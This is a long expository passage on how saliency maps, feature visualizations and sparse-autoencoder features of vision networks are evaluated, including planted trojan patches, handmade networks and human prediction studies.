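The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. If a map marks the object and the program greys it out, a retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the grey pixels. Accuracy stays high, so a good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on masks showing which pixels had been removed reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full photographs.

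They make the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new value = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) + a little noise

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement:

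| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top pixels first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing top pixels first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, top pixels last | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), omits retraining because retraining hardly changes the ranking once the holes are less visible. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The better agreement between rankings shows that the result depends less on arbitrary choices, though the rankings could still be consistently wrong. Also, all eight methods were versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

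ROAD suits a single neuron because it keeps the original network. An experimenter could record the activation of a unit in channel 151 instead of the classifier's accuracy. But the effect of filling in the removed pixels depends on how the map arranges them. If a map marks a whole eye, the surrounding skin colour fills the hole and the eye disappears. If it marks scattered dots within the eye, the dark pixels between them fill the gaps and the eye is restored.

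### Planting the answer

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to respond to patches they had chosen. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs, adding a 64-by-64-pixel patch and a false label to one in every 3,000. One patch, a smiley-face emoji, then made the network classify other photographs as bullfrogs. Such a planted response is called a trojan, and the patch is its trigger. The patches worked on at least 85% of the photographs they were meant to affect, so a faithful map of the "bullfrog" score should mark the emoji.

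They tested 16 methods from the software library Captum on 100 photographs with patches. The correct answer was a mask with a 1 for every pixel under the patch and a 0 everywhere else. Map values ranged from −1 to 1, and the score was the average L1 distance, the mean absolute difference between the map and the mask.

Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but most of them almost never beat a blank map, which was zero everywhere. Only occlusion, the method from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, consistently beat the blank map.

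Casper and colleagues caution that a map can have a higher error than a blank map and still be informative, because it can draw attention to the trigger without covering exactly the right pixels. A patch of this size covers 8.2% of the photograph, so the blank map's average error is 0.082. Suppose another map gives the correct value of 1 to half the patch, 0 to the other half, and 0.1 to everything outside. Its error is 0.041 + 0.092 = 0.133, which is higher than the blank map's, although anyone looking at it would notice the emoji. But they also point out that a blank map is easy to beat, since a map that marked a single pixel under the trigger and nothing else would have a lower error.

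A later version of the paper uses the correlation between map and mask instead, and adds a second network, VGG-19. Occlusion was then the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including the gradient, beat it modestly on average. The comparison with the edge detector therefore depends on the measure, perhaps because maps that are dim almost everywhere score well on L1 distance. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its success with one compact patch may not extend to a pair of eyes and a mouth.

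A saliency map can also show where a feature lies without showing what about it matters. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* describes a network that told cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, which looked sensible but did not show that only the colour mattered. In another example, half of the training photographs of cats had a watermark in one corner. The network misclassified many cats without a watermark as dogs, but few of their maps highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are poor at showing what is missing, although it adds that the network may have made some of these mistakes for other reasons.

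A planted patch reliably shows which pixels matter only if the network uses all of it. If the network recognizes the emoji by its two dots, a map that marks only the dots is correct, and the mask is wrong to include the rest of the emoji. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes earlier trojan tests for not defining the correct answer strictly enough, and proposes a benchmark that defines it using the trigger's control over the network.

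*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) builds its benchmark from X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around the relevant areas. An editing program alters only the area in the box, and an image stays in the benchmark only if this test shows that the area drives the model's prediction. The same precaution would help with portraits, where an outline of the eyes should serve as the correct answer for a face unit only after an experimenter has changed the eyes and seen the activation change.

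### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures for *FunnyBirds*, showing birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Some of the training pictures show birds with parts missing, so a bird without eyes is within the network's training distribution.

They measure how much a part matters by removing it and recording the drop in the class score. They then add up the map's values over each part and compare the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the drops. The correctness score is (1 + rank correlation)/2, averaged over the test pictures, so a map unrelated to the drops scores about 0.5. Other scores check whether the map marks all the relevant parts, leaves out irrelevant ones, and changes when someone asks about a different species.

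The results across 24 combinations of network and method differ sharply from ROAR's. Integrated gradients, which ROAR had placed below random, did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Taking their absolute values made the overall score slightly worse, although squaring them had helped in ROAR. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another.

Every method was weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the maps can find important areas but can't reliably show how important each one is. They also suggest that a map may be too simple a description of the network. Their test treats each part as if it contributed separately, which they acknowledge may not be true.

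### Rankings in 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applies 13 methods to eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its scores, the pointing game, records how often a map's highest value falls inside a box around the object. Another measures what share of the map's total falls within the object's exact outline. A third measures how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly, and lower values are better. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, the only purely convolutional network in the comparison and so the closest to AlexNet:

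| Method | Peak inside the box | Share inside the outline | Change in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.273 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.607 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.189 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.242 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | Not reported | 0.938 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | Not reported | 0.887 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.770 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | Not reported |

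The pointing game can't distinguish between the best methods. Most objects are large and central, so even a random point lands in the box 61% of the time. On Swin-B, a transformer, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 51% of its map fell inside the object's outline. Occlusion, which clearly did best in the trojan test, was only average at finding the object and had the least stable map in the table.

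The rankings also change with the network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Grad-CAM was the best or joint best at the pointing game on several networks, but on EfficientViT-B2 it scored 0.55, below the random point's score. The benchmark also tested faithfulness directly by correlating the map's values with the changes in output after altering groups of pixels, but this test hardly distinguished the methods.

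These results don't show whether darker eyes or rosier lips would raise an activation, because *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 methods on three sets of photographs and two networks, using nine measures. Some of the measures check whether the size and sign of a map's values match the changes in the output, and others check whether the map marks the object.

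No overall ranking can settle which method is most faithful, because the measures test different claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes the drop after removing the top pixels, the drop after keeping only those pixels, and how closely the map's total matches the change from a baseline. Methods that satisfy completeness automatically pass the last measure.

### From class scores to a unit

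Deletion, insertion and ROAD only need a number to measure, so they can use an internal unit's activation without any change to the network. But the controls need adjusting. A random ranking should include only pixels in the unit's receptive field, because otherwise a map could beat it just by staying inside the field. A second control should rank pixels by their closeness to the centre of the field, where influence is usually strongest.

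The rankings of methods don't carry over as easily. They differ between networks even when all the maps explain class scores, so a method that works well for "bullfrog" in a ResNet may do badly for channel 151.

Setting a unit's weights by hand gives a more certain answer than only designing the pictures, because a trained network may ignore objects that are relevant to its task. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures while ignoring the objects in the centre.

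They therefore built a 17-layer network with weights they chose themselves, which finds the most common of several colours in a picture. Its early layers contain units that each detect one colour at one pixel. For the target colour (R, G, B), the unit's activation is

ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where I_R(r) is 1 if the pixel's red value r equals R and 0 for any other whole number, and likewise for green and blue. The unit is active only when all three match, so the correct map for it contains a single pixel.

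A gradient map can be wrong even for this small unit. Between whole numbers, each I rises in a straight line to its peak and then falls, so any change from the target colour lowers the activation. But at the peak, the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. Software usually treats the ReLU's gradient there as zero, which gives a gradient of +1 for red, green and blue, so the map wrongly shows that raising any of the three values would strengthen the response.

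Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSHAP, which combines ideas from DeepLIFT and SHAP, marked the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. When they added channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, tests based on altering pixels also became unreliable.

The invented face unit can serve as a similar test. Its weights fit into two convolutional layers, with a large filter that averages the eye, cheek and lip regions of aligned portraits. To make the test harder, the experimenter could add a hat. Two hidden units, P and Q, both measure the hat's brightness, and the face unit adds P and subtracts Q. The two cancel exactly, so the hat can't affect the activation. The correct answers for the original portrait are as follows, with each map's values added up over the region and occlusion using plain skin, which leaves the hat's contribution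 at zero:

| Region | What would raise the activation | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Drop after occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Darker eyes | −2 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Cheeks | Brighter cheeks | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Lips | Redder lips | +2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hat | Nothing | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation wrongly marks the hat and misses the lips, both because it drops negative signals. Occlusion gets the hat right but misses the cheeks, because the filling is as bright as they are. The gradient gets every row right, as expected, because the table's second column records exactly what a gradient calculates.

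Failing such a test proves that a method is unfaithful for at least one network, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful for a trained network. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of handmade networks with matching data, gives the same warning and includes trained networks for comparison.

An experimenter could plant a trojan, a feature known to affect the unit, by fine-tuning AlexNet until channel 151 also responds to a small green star. The star would then be placed beside a face within the unit's receptive field. Removing it should lower the unit's activation, which would confirm that the training worked. A faithful map should then mark the star for channel 151 and leave it unmarked for any channel whose activation stays the same when the star disappears or changes colour.

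## What can a person learn about the neuron from its maps?

Even a faithful map covers only one photograph, so it doesn't show what the neuron detects in general. A person can use maps to guess what that is, but has to test the guess on other images. In experiments, even pictures designed to explain a neuron improved people's predictions only slightly.

### From where to what

If a map of a face unit is bright at the eyes, the unit may respond to dark patches, to the contrast between eyes and skin, to the shape of an eye, or to a whole face in which the eyes matter most. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes this as the difference between where in an image a network responds and what it responds to there. A signed gradient adds a little information because it shows that darker eyes would raise the activation, but that could be true of all four kinds of unit.

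Further edits to the photograph can tell them apart. For an idealized unit of each kind, the activation would change as follows:

| The unit responds to | Darken the eyes and nearby skin equally | Replace each eye with an equally dark disc | Cover the nose and mouth with skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patches at the eyes | Rises | Same | Same |
| Contrast between eyes and skin | Same | Same | Same |
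| The shape of an eye | Same | Falls | Same |
| A whole face | Same | Falls | Falls |

Each kind of unit gives a different pattern across the three edits. A real unit would probably give a mixture of these patterns, but a person would still learn more about the unit from that mixture than from a bright spot over the eyes.

### Other photographs

Channel 151 also responded to the faces of a cat and some lions. Lions don't have rosy lips, so even a faithful map of a human portrait can't fully show what the channel responds to.

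Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two values, h for human faces and k for cat faces. For a human portrait, h is larger, so the unit's gradient is the gradient of h. The map is correct, but it doesn't show k. Maps of a hundred other human portraits would also leave out k, and only a photograph of a cat would reveal it.

Some real units combine things that have even less in common. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Someone who made maps only for photographs of animals would probably call it an animal-face detector.

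Another GoogLeNet unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its synthesized image contained eyes and downward curves. The researchers then synthesized several images at once, optimizing them to differ from one another as well as to activate the unit. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it most included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. A saliency map of a dog photograph could have correctly highlighted the head and still led a reader to think that the unit detected heads.

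### Images synthesized from noise

Feature visualization starts from random noise, so it seems to avoid the problem of relying on one photograph. Eyes and faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so even the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly can't show on their own which of the two it responds to. Feature visualization can synthesize an image that contains one without the other.

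A network may process synthesized images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this by adding a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Part of the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesized image. For photographs, the altered unit copies a feather-detecting unit, and for synthesized images it copies a different unit, such as one that detects donuts. Its feature visualization, which is a synthesized image, therefore shows a donut, although the unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. The researchers also made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

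Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested unaltered networks. They compared the activations that different images produce in each layer. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, and a good visualization of "cat" should activate those units too. The team found that visualizations mostly activated different units than photographs did. A synthesized face is therefore good evidence that such an image activates channel 151, but weaker evidence about how the channel responds to portraits.

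Constraining the images to look natural doesn't fully solve this. *Feature Visualization* points out that if a second model supplies realistic detail, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network being studied.

### Exaggerating a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* combines a map's focus on one photograph with the synthesis of a new image. The program starts from a real photograph x₀ and changes it to raise the chosen unit's activation a, while keeping the network's response close to its response to the original. It looks for the image x with the highest value of

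a(τ(x)) − λ · ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

Here τ is a random crop with added noise, which the program applies identically to both images. At each step, the program averages the result over 16 such transformations. The function f gives the activations of a chosen layer, called the regularization layer, and the double bars denote the distance between the two sets of activations. λ sets how heavily the program penalizes that distance. To suppress fine noise, the program adjusts the strength of coarse and fine patterns in the image instead of adjusting individual pixels.

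The choice of regularization layer greatly affects the result. If the program measures distance between raw pixels, it tends to spread faint patterns over the whole picture, because many tiny changes add up to a small distance. Measuring distance in an early layer discourages these patterns, because early layers contain edge detectors that respond strongly to them. Deep layers discard many visible details, so measuring distance there lets the program add objects that don't belong. The researchers got the best results with early layers.

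The invented face unit and its original portrait show what λ does. To keep the example simple, distance here means the distance between the three input values:

| λ | Cheeks | Eyes | Lips | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With no penalty, the eyes turn completely black. With λ = 4, the penalty outweighs any gain and the portrait stays as it was. At values in between, the eyes become darker, the cheeks brighter and the lips a little redder. *Feature Accentuation* likewise finds that λ has to lie within a range that depends on the network and layer but varies much less from image to image.

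The result is easier to understand than a gradient map because the viewer sees darker eyes instead of a patch of negative numbers, but it's also easy to misread. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the program added features of a school bus, even though the iguana had lowered the network's score for that class. They warn that a viewer could conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original.

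The same can happen with a portrait. The program will redden lips that have no redness, even though they contribute nothing to the invented unit's activation. If the lips are already so red that more red wouldn't raise the activation, the program will leave them alone, although removing their colour would lower it. The changes therefore show what would raise the activation rather than what produced it.

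To fix this, the researchers add a mask made from an attribution map, so that changes appear only where the original photograph already activated the unit. Most software scales each map separately, which can make a trivial effect look strong. The researchers instead choose two percentiles of the map values across many photographs. The mask hides changes where the map's value is below the lower percentile, shows them fully above the upper one, and fades them in between. The mask can be only as faithful as the map it is made from. For internal channels, that map is the channel's own grid of activations, which shows roughly where the channel responds but not which pixels cause the response.

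They also repeated the path test of Geirhos and colleagues with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. After exaggeration, the images' activations correlated more strongly with those of natural photographs of the same class than the natural photographs' activations did with one another. The correlations were much weaker for ordinary feature visualizations. This is good evidence that starting from a photograph helps, though the penalty partly guarantees the result by keeping an early layer's response close to its response to a real photograph. The test covered only class scores. Testing channel 151 would require comparing exaggerated portraits with other photographs that activate the channel.

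### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

A person who understands a neuron should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Feature Accentuation* tested this with 50 units from one layer of GoogLeNet. For each unit, the researchers chose an image that activated it strongly but whose representation in the network was unlike that of the image that activated it most. Participants then saw two new images, both similar to the chosen one, and had to pick the one that activated the unit. The other didn't activate it at all.

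About 98 people took part in each of three groups:

| Explanation shown | Average accuracy | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| The unit's strongest image | 55.9% | 14 |
| An exaggerated version of the unusual image | 58.4% | 22 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for exaggeration (p = 0.021), but it was only 2.5 percentage points better than showing the strongest image. For about a third of the units, people did best, or joint best, with no explanation. The task was deliberately hard because both images resembled the one to explain, so it was a fair test of whether people had identified the exact feature. The results suggest that they mostly had not.

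Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task closer to occlusion. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the channel's average activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

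Before choosing, most participants saw nine reference images for the channel. There were five groups of 50 people, recruited online, and each person answered 18 main questions. The two lead researchers also took the test, to show how well experts could do:

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Natural photographs | 67% | 73% |
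| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualizations improved accuracy by only seven percentage points, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. People could do fairly well without any information about the channel. Always choosing the copy of the image that left the main object more visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

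Results varied widely between channels. One that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern was easy, but people scored close to chance on many others. A face detector might be among the easier ones, because most people know what to look for. But a 90-pixel square can cover a whole face in many photographs, so someone could answer correctly without knowing whether the channel depended on the eyes.

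Newer visualizations may be more useful. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a version of this experiment with 174 participants, in which the type of visualization did affect accuracy. But that experiment used units from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class that people can name. *VITAL* (2025) included inner neurons in a study with 58 participants, who judged how well synthesized images matched photographs that activate the same neuron. A good match makes an image easier to recognize, but it doesn't show that people can predict the effect of covering an eye.

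### Do maps add anything to looking at examples?

Even faithful saliency maps are arguably not worth using. Each map concerns a single image, so it gives little help in predicting what the network will do with very different images. An experimenter could also learn the same things by running the network on many test images and noting which features go with which responses. For example, this would show, without a map, whether channel 151 responds only to photographs with faces.

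The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues somewhat supports this view. Their partly blurred photographs work much like simple saliency maps, because only the most important patch is sharp. People who saw them did no better than people who saw the whole photographs. The evidence is limited because the patch was large and the blur removed context that might have helped.

A map can suggest a hypothesis, which an intervention can then test. Test images alone often can't separate features that occur together, such as eyes and faces. A map that highlights the eyes gives the experimenter a reason to edit the eyes and leave the rest of the face alone. The result of the edit doesn't depend on whether the map was faithful. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to test specific changes directly.

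Maps are most helpful when they show something unexpected. Anyone studying a face detector would think to test the eyes even without a map, but few would think to test collars. Zeiler and Fergus's maps, for example, highlighted background grass that someone looking only at the photographs could easily have missed.

An unfaithful map can mislead an experimenter even if they test the regions it highlights. Editing a wrongly highlighted wall will expose the mistake, but if the map wrongly leaves out the lips, perhaps because their colour has saturated, the experimenter may never test them. It's therefore worth testing some unmarked regions too. One could measure how useful a map is by counting the edits needed to find an important feature with it, and comparing that with the number needed when a person chooses the edits from the photographs alone. The planted green star would suit this comparison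 because the experimenter knows the answer in advance.

### Neurons and learned features

Some units respond to both animal faces and cars, so a single neuron may not be the right thing to explain. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features.

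Combining neurons can separate the features. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 3 for both faces and cars, while neuron Q has 0 for faces and 3 for cars. Then P − Q is 3 for faces and 0 for cars. Such a weighted combination is called a direction in the layer's activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns many directions at once. It rewrites a layer's activations h as

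h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each z is the strength of one feature. Training makes the sum match h closely while keeping most of the z values at zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing that a person can recognize.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find learned directions easier to understand than neurons. They used two convolutional networks and a related method that allows only positive values. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, then chose which of two new photographs matched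 them.

In the versions designed to prevent people from simply matching categories such as "monkey", the results were:

| Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage grew in deeper layers, but people also did well with neurons compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment measured whether the photographs had something recognizable in common, not whether anyone could tell which part of a face mattered.

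The difference may be larger in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that raters who didn't know whether they were looking at SAE features or neurons found the features easier to interpret in every layer. One feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. Small selections of features also reproduced a supervised transformer's class scores better than small selections of neurons did, scoring 94.1% against 61.4%, where 100% would be a perfect match.

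### Maps of learned features

Saliency maps are especially useful in transformers, because patches exchange information and a feature can be active on one patch because of what is in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a feature for "despair" that was most active on a patch of background floor. Its attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when a frowning face was also present.

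They also describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. As with the whole-face unit in the table of edits, no single part of the face is enough to activate it. In one late layer, about 14% of the 100 features they inspected were most active at positions away from the evidence that caused the activity. Such features were rare in early layers.

Han and colleagues checked their maps with an insertion test, which adds patches of a photograph to a blank image. The feature's activation recovered faster when patches were added in the order given by the maps than when the patches where the feature was most active were added first. Maps from AttnLRP did better than those from integrated gradients or plain gradients. The test provides direct evidence about internal features, which most tests of saliency maps do not. But as in other insertion tests, the partly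 filled images differ from those the model was trained on.

People can also be confident about features they misunderstand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), 377 participants studied SAE features from six vision transformers. For each feature, they saw a synthesized image and nine photographs, each with a heat map. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, typical clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks. Participants scored lowest on DINOv2's features, although they were more confident about those than about any other network's.

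People could usually find the right region in a new photograph, which is encouraging. But the correct answer came from another saliency map, made with RISE, which covers random parts of the image. The test therefore shows that people can predict the map, which is evidence that they can predict the feature only if the map is faithful. The networks ranked in broadly the same order when the researchers scored the clicks with a different kind of map.

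### Is a single neuron still the right thing to explain?

It can also be hard to tell how understandable learned features are. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and image collection. The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, but measures of the features' interpretability mostly disagreed with one another. One of these measures, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), had matched people's judgements in 79% of cases in its original study. That measure didn't correlate with Chiaburu and colleagues' own, which also agreed with people's judgements in a small test.

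*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea as the weight-scrambling test for maps. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit the network's behaviour. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found something the network uses.

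SAEs also need a lot of data, and the features they learn depend on that data. For these reasons, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies networks that control robots, analyzes only single neurons. The network's weights define each neuron, while two SAEs trained on the same layer may learn different features.

Explaining a single neuron is still the right approach when the question is about that neuron, such as whether darker eyes would raise the activation of a unit in channel 151. Learned features are usually a better starting point for understanding how a network represents faces, especially in transformers and deep layers, but they need the same tests as neurons. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats them as hypotheses to check with controlled experiments, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft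 Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar-looking top images don't show that a feature affects the network's behaviour.

The same kinds of maps work for features as for neurons. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the signed map for the feature P − Q is the map for neuron P minus the map for neuron Q at the same position. If darker eyes raise both P and Q by 0.2, they leave P − Q unchanged. The eyes would then be bright on both neurons' maps and blank on the feature's map, and all three maps would be correct.
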